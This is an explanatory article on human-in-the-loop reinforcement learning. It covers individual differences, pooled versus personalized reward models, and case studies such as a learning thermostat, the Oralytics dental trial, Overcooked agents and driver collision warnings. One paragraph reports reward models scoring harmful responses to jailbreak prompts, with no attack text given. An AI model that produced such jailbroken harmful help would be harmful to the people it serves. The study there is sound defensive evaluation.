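# Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning and Human Variability: How Agents Adapt to Individuals, and the Safety Problems That Follow

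## How a learning agent works with a person in the loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome, and it learns to choose high-scoring actions more often. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the agent learns partly from a person's reactions, feedback or corrections while it acts. Examples include a driver-assistance system that times its collision warnings to one driver's reflexes, a phone app that learns when a walking reminder prompts someone to get up, and a chatbot whose maker tunes it on users' ratings.

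Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that all reinforcement learning is human-in-the-loop, because someone has to define the problem, judge the finished agent and decide where it runs. This broader definition is reasonable, but human variability causes the most trouble when the agent learns from a particular person's behaviour. For example, two drivers can react differently to the same warning, and one driver's reaction can change between Monday morning and Friday night.

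### A thermostat that learns one occupant

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the basic terms. At each decision time, the agent observes a *state*, which is whatever it can measure of the situation. It selects an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for selecting actions, which assigns a probability to each action given the current state and perhaps the history before it.

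A thermostat controller by Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, makes a good running example. They started from a public dataset in which 14 people wore sensors during everyday activities and voted on whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or left as they were. For each participant the team trained a separate model that turns heart rate, skin temperature and weather data into probabilities for the three votes. Those probabilities, the sensor readings and the controller's previous action make up the state. The actions are eleven steps from −5 (colder) to +5 (warmer), and the reward is

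R = w₁·p − w₂·|a| − w₃·[a differs from the previous action] − w₄·E

where p is the model's probability, after the adjustment, that the occupant wants no further change. The other terms charge the controller for the size of the adjustment a, for switching from its last action, and for an estimate E of energy use. The weights w set how much each counts.

The study used data from real people but simulated the heating. Because the dataset has no indoor temperatures, the controller adjusted a stand-in for the room, and the model predicted the resulting comfort. Those predictions varied in quality. For one participant, the model matched 89% of the votes but did no better than chance on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. This can happen when a model predicts the most common vote nearly every time.

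Q-learning is one of the methods that Ihianle and colleagues tried. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every action it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

R is the reward the agent has just received. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the new state s′, and it estimates the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of that future reward; by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), an agent with γ = 0.9 looks roughly ten decisions ahead. The whole bracket is the error, the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update corrects.

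Suppose the occupant is reading in the evening, and the table's entry for raising the temperature by two steps is 0.40. The controller raises the temperature. The probability that the occupant wants no further change is 0.70, and penalties subtract 0.10, so the reward R is 0.60. If the best entry in the new state is 0.50 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, and the error is 1.05 − 0.40 = 0.65. With α = 0.12, one of the four learning rates in the experiment, the entry rises from 0.40 to 0.478.

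The agent improves its table only for the actions it has tried in the states it has visited. Q-learning provably reaches the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but an agent that always takes the action it currently rates best will not do that. The agent therefore needs to balance *exploitation*, taking the action that already looks best, with *exploration*, deliberately trying actions that look inferior or uncertain. The simplest method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost by not having taken the best action for that person from the start. Gazi and colleagues note that nobody can calculate regret in a real deployment, because nobody knows the best policy.

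Designers often drop the look-ahead and treat the task as a *contextual bandit* problem, in which the agent sees a context, picks an action and collects a reward, and the action has no effect on the next context. This is equivalent to setting γ to zero, so the entry in the example above would rise only to 0.424. A bandit has far less to learn, but it ignores delayed effects, such as a user slowly tiring of notifications. In the simulated comparison by Ihianle and colleagues, the bandit achieved the highest predicted comfort and the highest average reward, while Q-learning produced more comfort per unit of adjustment. The simulated room lacked a real building's thermal behaviour, which probably limited the benefit of looking ahead, so the ranking may not hold in an actual house.

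*Thompson sampling* is a way to explore by trying each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. Say a health app has sent ten morning reminders, six of which led to a walk, and two evening reminders, one of which did. If the app started by treating all success rates as equally likely, its distributions for the two rates are now beta(7, 5) and beta(2, 2). Mornings have the better average, but there is a 38% chance that evenings are better, so the app chooses an evening reminder next with that probability. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which the method picks three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It keeps trying the third action because that action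 could still be the best, and it almost never tries the second, which the data have nearly ruled out.

### What the person contributes

A person can play several roles in this loop, each giving the agent a different signal. The most direct is supplying the reward. In TAMER, a 2008 method that Retzlaff and colleagues describe, a person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback, and the agent chooses the actions it predicts will earn approval. Chatbot developers have people compare answers, train a *reward model* to predict their preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. A rating scores what the agent did but doesn't specify what would have been better.

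A demonstrator fills that gap by performing the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations, which stand on their own, from corrections, which improve on something flawed that the agent did. Demonstrations can carry more information than ratings. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal tells the robot about the rug but nothing about the goal. A person who demonstrates a route could have ended it anywhere, so their choice of endpoint is also evidence.

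Correctors take over the controls, typically from a robot, when things go wrong. The takeover shows both when the person lost patience and what they did next, and methods differ in which of these they use. *BEE* (2026) traces the history from DAgger, in which an always-available expert supplies the right action for situations the robot got itself into, to HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in. *ReF-HIL* (2026) objects that storing corrections as extra training data ignores the person's judgement that the current behaviour should stop. RLIF, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarizes, uses that judgement by treating the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so it can tolerate a person who is mediocre at the controls.

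Rescues can also teach the agent to overvalue its mistakes. If a person saves a failing attempt and the task succeeds, ordinary value learning passes credit back to the mistake that made the rescue necessary, as *ReF-HIL* points out. Corrections can also be better in some respects than in others. *BEE* criticizes an earlier method for giving each situation a single reliability score, since someone might guide a gripper well sideways but badly in depth.

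Often the person is part of the agent's environment rather than its teacher. The agent responds to the person's body and habits by measuring reactions, such as whether the occupant's skin warms or the app's user walks, without learning the reasons for them. For example, a user who ignored a reminder may have been in a meeting, or may be about to delete the app.

The person can also be acting and learning in the same task as the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who acts on an estimate of the reward that approaches the true reward over time. An agent that assumed this person was already an expert would mistake their early errors for preferences. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 robot studies with real participants. It stresses that the person responds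 to the robot while the robot adapts to the person, so what the robot has to learn keeps changing. Ten of those studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, which is weak evidence for claims about how people in general adapt.

Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment to test whether the person or the system should initiate feedback. Participants judged how a robot moved around them, either when prompted or whenever they chose. Feedback that people gave on their own initiative tracked their sense of safety better. The same person in the same role can therefore give better or worse feedback depending on when the system collects it.

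### Reading a choice that may be a slip

People slip, guess and lose interest, so an agent needs some rule for how far to trust a single choice. The usual one is the *noisy-choice model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value. In the notation of Jeon and colleagues, the probability of choosing option c is

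P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option the person had, and β measures how consistently they pick options with higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose the thermostat offers 21 or 23 degrees to an occupant for whom 23 is worth 2 and 21 is worth 1. With β = 1, the occupant picks 23 with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is about 95%. The agent uses the same formula in reverse to infer the occupant's preference from their choices. Suppose it starts out considering "prefers 23" and "prefers 21" equally likely, where the second hypothesis swaps the two values. With β = 1, one choice of 23 raises the probability of "prefers 23" to about 73%, and a second raises it to about 88%.

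Jeon and colleagues showed that almost any human behaviour fits the formula once someone has specified the options the person had and the robot behaviour each one stands for. For example, a person with an off switch can let the robot finish its motion or make it stop where it is, so pressing the switch is evidence that stopping was worth more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

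The Boltzmann model of choice has a weakness that matters when comparing people. Choices reveal only the product of the reward and β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the higher-reward option. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so an occupant who picks 23 degrees 73% of the time may care mildly and choose attentively, or care a great deal and press buttons carelessly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β, standard practice avoids the problem by fixing one β for all feedback.

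The formula also requires that the odds between two options not depend on the other options available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proves that only the exponential form satisfies this requirement and a few milder ones, and says that the requirement breaks down when options are similar. Pitis is concerned with how agents ought to choose, but models of people have the same weakness. If an occupant is indifferent between 20 and 24 degrees and gets a third button for 24.1, the model predicts that they will choose 20 about a third of the time instead of half, even though a real occupant would hardly notice the new button.

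### Two kinds of variability, and three reasons for one of them

*Between-person variability* is the difference in how people respond to the same situation, and *within-person variability* is the difference in how one person responds to the same situation at different times. Engineers often call the first "inter-human" and the second "intra-human" variability, but the labels are sometimes swapped. For example, *FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021) swaps them in the abstract but uses them in the usual way in the body.

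Within-person variability can be large. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy*, people rated themselves repeatedly in daily life, and 61% of the variance in fatigue was within persons, with 57 percentage points coming from moment-to-moment changes within a day. For sadness, the within-person share was only 17%. An app that used only each user's average would therefore capture most of the variance in sadness but less than half of the variance in fatigue.

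Psychologists have long divided this variation further. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) distinguishes fluctuation over days or weeks from slow and sometimes permanent change over years, and divides the fluctuation into random and structured variation. A learning agent needs to distinguish slow change, random fluctuation and structured fluctuation, since each calls for a different response.

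*Noise* is momentary and has no usable pattern, as when the occupant hits the wrong button. The agent corrects for it by averaging over many observations.

*Dependence on unobserved context* looks like noise to the agent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the data, such as the day of the week, the rater's income or the rater's identity. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where the learner sees the option a but not the context z. Suppose an occupant always wants 21 degrees after exercise and 23 otherwise, and exercises on three days in ten. The occupant is perfectly consistent, but a thermostat that cannot sense exercise records someone who picks 23 on 70% of days. The noisy-choice model fits that record exactly, with β times the reward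 gap equal to 0.85. Averaging over more days would not help the thermostat predict which temperature the occupant wants on a given day, but a heart-rate sensor would. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that ordinary noise can be expressed as hidden context, so the distinction between the two depends partly on what the system records.

*Drift* is lasting change in a person's preferences or responses. It makes old data misleading, so the agent should forget them. In Q-learning, the learning rate α determines how quickly old data lose influence, even if the designers didn't choose it for that purpose. With α = 0.05, the lowest rate in the thermostat experiment, an observation loses half its influence after about 14 further updates of the same entry. With α = 0.16, the highest, it takes about four. A higher rate lets the agent follow drift faster but also makes it react more to accidental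 inputs. The agent's own actions can also cause drift.

### Why people make hard environments

Gazi and colleagues trace much of the gap between research and practice to two challenges, which they find especially pressing in systems that deal with people. The agent cannot interact extensively with its target environment or an accurate simulator of it, and the environment changes substantially between deployments. They contrast this with an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo in 2022. That agent trained entirely in simulation, where crashes did no damage, and then raced without learning further, because the cars and tracks behaved the same way every time.

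A thermostat that learns from its occupants gets little feedback. Even if it sorted every situation into just twelve states, its eleven actions would give it 132 table entries to fill. An occupant who voted ten times a day would need about two weeks to supply one vote for each entry, and many of those votes would be complaints about a bedroom that the controller had chilled as an experiment. Exploration can harm people, burden them or drive them away, and the learning ends if they remove the app. Early performance therefore matters more than long-run guarantees. An algorithm can have an excellent bound on its total regret and still behave erratically in its first weeks, which may be the only time a given patient uses it.

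Changes between deployments limit how much earlier data can help. HeartSteps, an app that prompts people to be physically active, was first used with sedentary adults in the US Midwest. The next two rounds were for adults with stage 1 hypertension in the Northwest, and the fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest. The participants differed somewhat from round to round, and phones and sensors changed in the meantime. In clinical trials, designers also generally have to finalize the learning algorithm in advance, and repairing it midway may invalidate the results.

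The standard remedy for scarce data is *pooling*, or learning one model from many people's data. According to Gazi and colleagues, pooling makes early decisions steadier but risks pulling the policy towards the population average. Researchers disagree about how far to pool, and four views recur. Some favour a single policy for everyone, because there is much more pooled data than data on any one person. Others favour a model for each person, because an average may suit nobody. A third group assumes that the person is normally a fellow actor, and studies how person and agent adapt to each other. A fourth would set fixed limits on what the agent may adapt, however persuasive the data about an individual look. There are also intermediate positions, notably *partial pooling*, which combines a shared model with each person's deviation from it.

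These views differ partly on questions of measurement: how much of the apparent difference between people is real rather than chance, and how quickly an agent can learn enough about one person to justify the effort. The remaining disagreement is about what can go wrong. An agent may misread the person or change the preferences it was supposed to serve. One that learns from ratings may come to treat its most easily influenced users worst. A system that adapts closely to one person may do so at the expense of others in the same house, or reveal things that person never chose to share.

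## The case for one policy learned from everyone

The simplest way to handle differences between people is to learn one policy from everyone's data and use it for everyone. This approach can make sense even if people differ, either because an agent will rarely have enough data about one person to do better than the shared policy, or because thorough training can make the differences harmless.

The statistical argument for pooling users' data is that it gives the agent more data for each number it has to estimate. Suppose an app needs to know how many seconds a reminder adds to one user's toothbrushing. This user's brushing time varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and the true effect of a reminder varies between users with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. An estimate from n of the user's own sessions, half of them with a reminder, has an error variance of 4 ×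 40²/n. The average effect across a very large group has almost no sampling error, but it misses the user's own deviation from the group, which has a variance of 5². The personal estimate becomes more accurate only after 256 sessions, or about four months of brushing twice a day. New users benefit most from pooling because the group's estimate is available on their first day.

A single policy is also easier to test before release and to inspect after a failure, because policies learned separately for each user may fail in different ways. And a developer who doesn't tailor the agent to each user has less reason to keep detailed files on them.

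### One reward model for all raters

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers pool all the raters' comparisons into one dataset, ignoring who made which choice. They then use the noisy-choice model to fit a single reward model to that dataset.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If one answer wins 70% of its comparisons with another, the fitted scores are the same whether every rater picks it 70% of the time, or 70% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. In effect, the model represents disagreement between raters as inconsistency in a single rater.

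*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues against learning one policy from everyone, but two of its points support the practice. First, well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, while the resulting chatbots serve billions of people. Most users will never supply enough comparisons to train their own reward model, so any workable alternative still has to use other people's data. Second, Gârbacea wants safety constraints to stay the same for all users.

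### Practising with many kinds of partner

Developers of agents that work alongside people have tried to make differences between those people harmless by having the agents practise with a wide range of partners. Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and then plate and deliver it. Both players receive the same reward for each delivery.

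*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used the game to test agents trained by self-play, meaning practice with copies of themselves. Self-play had already produced champions at competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent, but in a shared kitchen a partner's mistake or unexpected habit hurts both players. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents moved as if traffic ran in only one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

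The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and trained an agent to cook with that model. They then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the model outscored those trained without human data in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. But the model blended all the recorded players into one typical cook, and it imitated them very poorly in two of the kitchens.

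Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the typical cook with a crowd. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, begins by training 32 agents separately in self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they settle into different habits. The team saves three copies of each, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained, and the final agent practises with all 96. Its objective is the average score over partners drawn at random from this pool:

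J(π) = E[ S(π, partner) ]

The partners no longer learn, so the agent has to do all the adjusting. In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with any rival agent, including one trained on imitations of people. Participants also preferred it as a partner. The training partners had to vary in skill. When the researchers left out the untrained and half-trained ones, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. The method needs no recordings of people, so it is also the best example of the privacy argument. Some exoskeleton controllers are trained in a similar way, with simulated bodies instead of simulated cooks.

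Work since 2025 has complicated the explanation for these results. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to trace most of the failures to agents landing in situations they had never seen. In one difficult kitchen, self-play agents scored 163 with copies of themselves but only 59 with independently trained partners. Starting practice games from a wider range of situations raised the score with those partners to 140, although the agents still practised only with themselves. Carroll and colleagues had wondered in 2019 whether training one agent on many kitchens would have a similar effect. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training an agent on generated, solvable kitchens without varied partners. With real people, that agent outscored agents trained on a population of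 partners and received the best ratings of any method.

Varied partners still help when the kitchens vary too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two and trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner to some extent. In a simple foraging task with simulated partners, an agent trained with varied environments alone scored about half as much as the combined agent when both the partner and the layout were new. In Overcooked, 73 real participants scored higher with the combined agent than with any of five rivals, in two kitchens it hadn't trained in. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports better scores and fewer physical conflicts with 40 real participants, after its agent trained with a variety of deliberately imperfect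 partners.

The agent that Zhang and colleagues built also shows that a single policy can treat partners differently. It has a memory of the current game, and the researchers could extract an estimate of the partner's skill from that memory. With a well-trained simulated partner, the agent dropped its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to do the same. With a weaker one, it went out of its way to finish a soup that was nearly ready. The estimates for human players loosely tracked the players' self-reported experience. The agent adapts this way with one set of learned parameters and no stored profile of anyone.

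Remembering the current game may not be enough when partners have to invent a convention as they play. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens that require this and where no fixed policy can succeed. The existing methods they tested there struggled.

A more basic limit is that Overcooked players differ in skill and habits but all want to deliver soup. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known reward and doesn't infer preferences. These studies are good evidence that broad training can cope with differences in how people act, but they provide little evidence about whether it can cope with people who want different outcomes.

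### A dental trial that pooled everyone's data

Pooling is most attractive when data are scarce, as they are in a clinical trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush and decides twice a day whether to send a prompt encouraging good brushing. The trial ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each, which gives 140 decisions per person and 11,060 in total.

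The agent was a contextual bandit that used a form of Thompson sampling. It estimated the benefit of a prompt as a constant plus a weighted sum of four facts: the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday the agent re-estimated the constant and the four weights from all participants' data. Everyone shared these values, but two people with different recent brushing could still receive different prompts.

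Trella and colleagues expected participants to respond differently but pooled everyone's data anyway, because 140 noisy observations reveal little about one person and because pooling had performed better in every simulated version of the trial they built beforehand. After the trial, they fitted a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data and re-ran the trial 500 times in simulation, with and without pooling. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. At the 25th percentile of participants, both methods scored 43.0.

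The team concludes that pooling was worthwhile. A difference of a third of a second is too small to affect dental health, so it is fairer to say the two methods tied. A tie still supports pooling, because the argument for it is that learning separately for each person gains little from so few observations.

The pooled agent did learn something about when prompts help. Trella and colleagues compared its estimates with those from simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in the situation under study. The comparison supported the finding that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. An apparent benefit for some poor brushers in the morning was consistent with chance.

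The trial gives the auditing argument less support. The team had to finalize the algorithm before the trial began, as clinical trials usually require. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) uses Oralytics to show how to build automatic monitoring for such a system. In November 2023 the service went down for two days, and 23 participants' apps used schedules they had already downloaded. Separately learned policies would have needed the same protection, since the faults were in servers and databases. Pooling also makes the later analysis harder in one respect. As Gazi and colleagues note, one person's brushing affects which prompts everyone else receives, which makes participants' data statistically dependent.

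Oralytics did tailor one thing to each participant, the timing of prompts, by asking at the start when they usually brushed. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* that these times were often wrong. In half-days with both a prompt and brushing, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time. A prompt cannot improve brushing that is already over, so the bad timing probably weakened the effects the agent was trying to learn, along with any advantage of learning them separately for each participant.

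An ongoing randomized trial uses a method from Gullapalli and colleagues that keeps updating an estimate of each person's brushing times from that person's own data. Timing suits an individual model because the toothbrush records it directly and a routine soon becomes visible. The effect of a prompt is much harder to detect, so the case for pooling data across people is stronger there.

### When people differ for reasons the model cannot see

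The main objection to pooling is about preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that when hidden context affects people's choices, a pooled reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often.

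Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question with no caveats, one caveat, or many. Of its users, 60% prefer as few caveats as possible. The other 40% like one caveat best, then many, then none. The reward model is trained on the users' choices, without data on which group each user belongs to.

| Answer | Rank for 60% of users | Rank for 40% of users | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 |
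| One caveat | 2nd | 1st | 0.7 |
| Many caveats | 3rd | 2nd | 0.2 |

The direct answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The answer with one caveat beats the direct answer only 40% of the time but always beats the answer with many caveats, so it averages 70%. Fitting the reward model to these choices gives scores of about 0.31 for one caveat, 0 for the direct answer and −1.24 for many caveats. The chatbot therefore learns to add a caveat, even though most of its users prefer the direct answer. The fitted model also predicts that 58% of users would choose one caveat over a direct answer, when the true figure is 40%.

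The ranking depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the heavily qualified answer, the direct one would win by 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain by lying. If the majority claimed to prefer the heavily qualified answer to the one with a single caveat, the single-caveat answer's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and the direct answer, their favourite, would win.

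Whether the compromise is a mistake depends on how strongly people feel, which can't be inferred from their choices. Suppose the majority values the three answers, in the order of the table, at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.8. The answer with one caveat then has the highest average value, 0.88 against 0.60 for the direct answer. If the values are instead 1, 0.1 and 0 for the majority and 0.8, 1 and 0.9 for the minority, the direct answer wins by 0.92 to 0.46. Raters would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

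A pooled model can also fail minorities. In a hypothetical example from the same work, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so most users have slightly less to read, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

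Pooling is safer when the hidden variation behaves like random noise. If each option's value fluctuates independently and in the same way, the pooled model ranks options by average value under mild conditions. Groups with consistent tastes violate the independence assumption, because someone who dislikes one blunt answer will probably dislike the next.

### Acting cautiously where people disagree

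Defenders of a single model can reply that it should learn how much people disagree as well as what they prefer on average. *Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates a range of values for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range warns the developer that something missing from the data affects people's choices. The agent can also act on it by ranking answers by a value near the bottom of the range. An answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a first percentile of about −1.3, so a cautious agent would pass it over for one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, whose first percentile is about 0.27.

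The team tested this on a public dataset in which some human raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models were not told which criterion each rater had used. After training, they scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. The best cautious model did so in 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary one. The improvement depended on the caution, because the same model scored the harmful response higher in 32% of cases when responses were ranked by its average scores. The experiment is only indirect evidence about users with different values, since the disagreement came from two sets of instructions to raters and the 2023 reward models were scoring ready-made responses.

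In the medical example, caution would lead to the same compromise as the Borda count, because one caveat is the only answer that neither group ranks last. That protects the minority from the answer they like least, but the majority still doesn't get the answer they want. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) attributes this to distributional models averaging over the identity of the rater. They can represent a 60–40 split over each answer, but not that the same people are on the same side every time. A chatbot that represented this pattern could infer a user's group from their first few choices and stop adding the caveat for those who don't want it.

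## The case for a separate model for each person

A chatbot that infers which group a user belongs to still treats that user as a typical member of the group. Some researchers want agents to learn a policy or reward model for each individual instead. Engineers who build physical systems argue that bodies and habits differ, so a warning that gives one driver plenty of time may come too late for another. Chatbot researchers argue that people want different things.

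### Serving an average user who does not exist

In a position paper of June 2026, Gârbacea argues that a reward model trained on everyone's choices serves an "average user" who represents no real person well. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares the practice to making shoes in one size. The mismatch grows as people differ in more ways. Suppose users split 60–40 over how formal, how long and how direct answers should be, and the three splits are independent. A chatbot that followed the majority on all three would fully suit only about 22% of users.

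Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, as Gârbacea concedes, because it concerns rankings of separate options while reward models learn continuous scores. Gârbacea draws the more modest conclusion that any way of combining conflicting preferences favours someone, so a developer who treats disagreement as noise has still made a value judgement.

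Gârbacea argues that personal models benefit people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, prove a version of this for agents that plan and use tools. Asked to plan a one-day trip in Tokyo, such an agent might build the route around museums for one user and around anime for another. If users differ in this way, optimizing for each user is never worse than optimizing for all of them at once, since an agent can always ignore what it knows about the user. But a real agent has to learn its policy from data, so the statistical argument for pooling still applies.

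Gârbacea answers several practical objections. One is that most people seem satisfied with today's chatbots, and Gârbacea replies that they have never tried a personal one. Another is the computing load, which is manageable because a personal model can be a small add-on to a shared one, and one existing system serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor. Unstable preferences are a harder problem. Gârbacea argues that communication style and expertise are fairly stable while urgency and tolerance for risk depend on the situation, so the agent should learn them on different timescales. That is sensible, but the agent lacks the data it would need from each person to tell the stable traits from the situational ones.

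Training for individual users may still be necessary even as general models improve. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested current reward models on preferences specific to individual users and found a large gap that increasing model size alone did not close, although in one family of models the larger version beat the smaller in all three subject areas. Gârbacea would personalize style, tone, length and technical level, but not factual accuracy.

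### A collision warning on three timescales

The case for personal models in physical systems is older and is based on timing. A standard forward collision warning estimates the time to a crash from the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and sounds an alarm when that time falls below a fixed threshold. A distracted driver needs the alarm earlier, but an early alarm would annoy an attentive driver who likes to follow closely.

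In *Sentio*, Elmalaki, Tsai and Srivastava (2018) built a warning system that learns from the driver. Ordinary Q-learning struggles with this task because it observes, acts and updates its table in one regular cycle. But drivers may ignore a warning or respond after a varying delay of a few seconds (*Notes on "Sentio"*, an online summary).

Suppose the agent runs the full cycle every quarter of a second. It sounds a warning, the driver brakes 1.5 seconds later, and the gap to the car ahead begins to widen 3 seconds after the warning. At the first update the gap is still shrinking, so the agent lowers its estimate of the warning's value. Eleven updates later, the gap widens and the reward goes to whatever the agent was doing then, which was probably nothing. The agent may learn that staying silent works and that warnings are useless. Q-learning can pass credit back to earlier actions, but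 it has trouble doing so here unless the state records that the driver has just heard a warning.

Multisample Q-learning, the method in *Sentio*, separates the parts of the cycle and gives each its own interval:

- The sensing interval, Tₛ, is how often the agent reads its sensors.
- The acting interval, Tₐ, is how often it decides whether to warn. It has to be long enough for the driver to respond before the next decision.
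- The evaluation interval, Tₗ, is how long the agent waits before it scores the result. It has to cover the driver's reaction and the car's.

In a later driving simulation with the same method, the sensing interval was 0.25 seconds, the acting interval between 2 and 3.75 seconds, and the evaluation interval between 20 and 27.5 seconds. During such a long evaluation interval, the car ahead may turn off, which makes a pointless warning look successful. An agent that evaluates once every 20 seconds also gets only 90 results from a half-hour drive.

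Multisample Q-learning also handles some within-person variability. Because the agent keeps evaluating its actions, it can update its table when a driver's preferred distance changes.

Elmalaki and colleagues tested *Sentio* with several human drivers. Among distracted drivers, the false-negative rate fell from 55.90% with a standard warning system to 3.26%. They also report a 94.28% increase in safety and a 20.97% improvement in the driving experience. The safety increase probably reflects the same result, since the fall in false negatives is itself a reduction of about 94%. Because the comparison was with a standard warning system, it is good evidence that learning about the driver helps, but much weaker evidence that an agent should learn from one driver rather than from many.

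### An agent that sets the intervals for each driver

Multisample Q-learning adapts its warnings to the driver but uses the same acting and evaluation intervals for everyone. In *FaiR-IoT* (2021), Elmalaki added a second agent, the Governor, to learn those intervals for each person. (A third agent, the Mediator, balances the needs of people who share a space.)

The Governor is itself a Q-learner. Its state is the current pair of intervals, (Tₗ, Tₐ). It can raise, lower or keep each interval, which gives nine possible actions. The evaluation interval may never be shorter than the acting interval. Elmalaki had the Governor change the intervals in small steps because a sudden change in how often the system acts could spoil the driver's experience.

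At the start of the loop, the warning agent learns under the current intervals until its reward stops improving. The Governor records the agent's performance, p, then changes the intervals by a step and lets the agent learn again, which gives a new performance, p′. The Governor's reward is a weighted difference between p′ and p, positive if the change helped and negative if it hurt. It then updates its table and chooses its next step, exploring at random 20% of the time.

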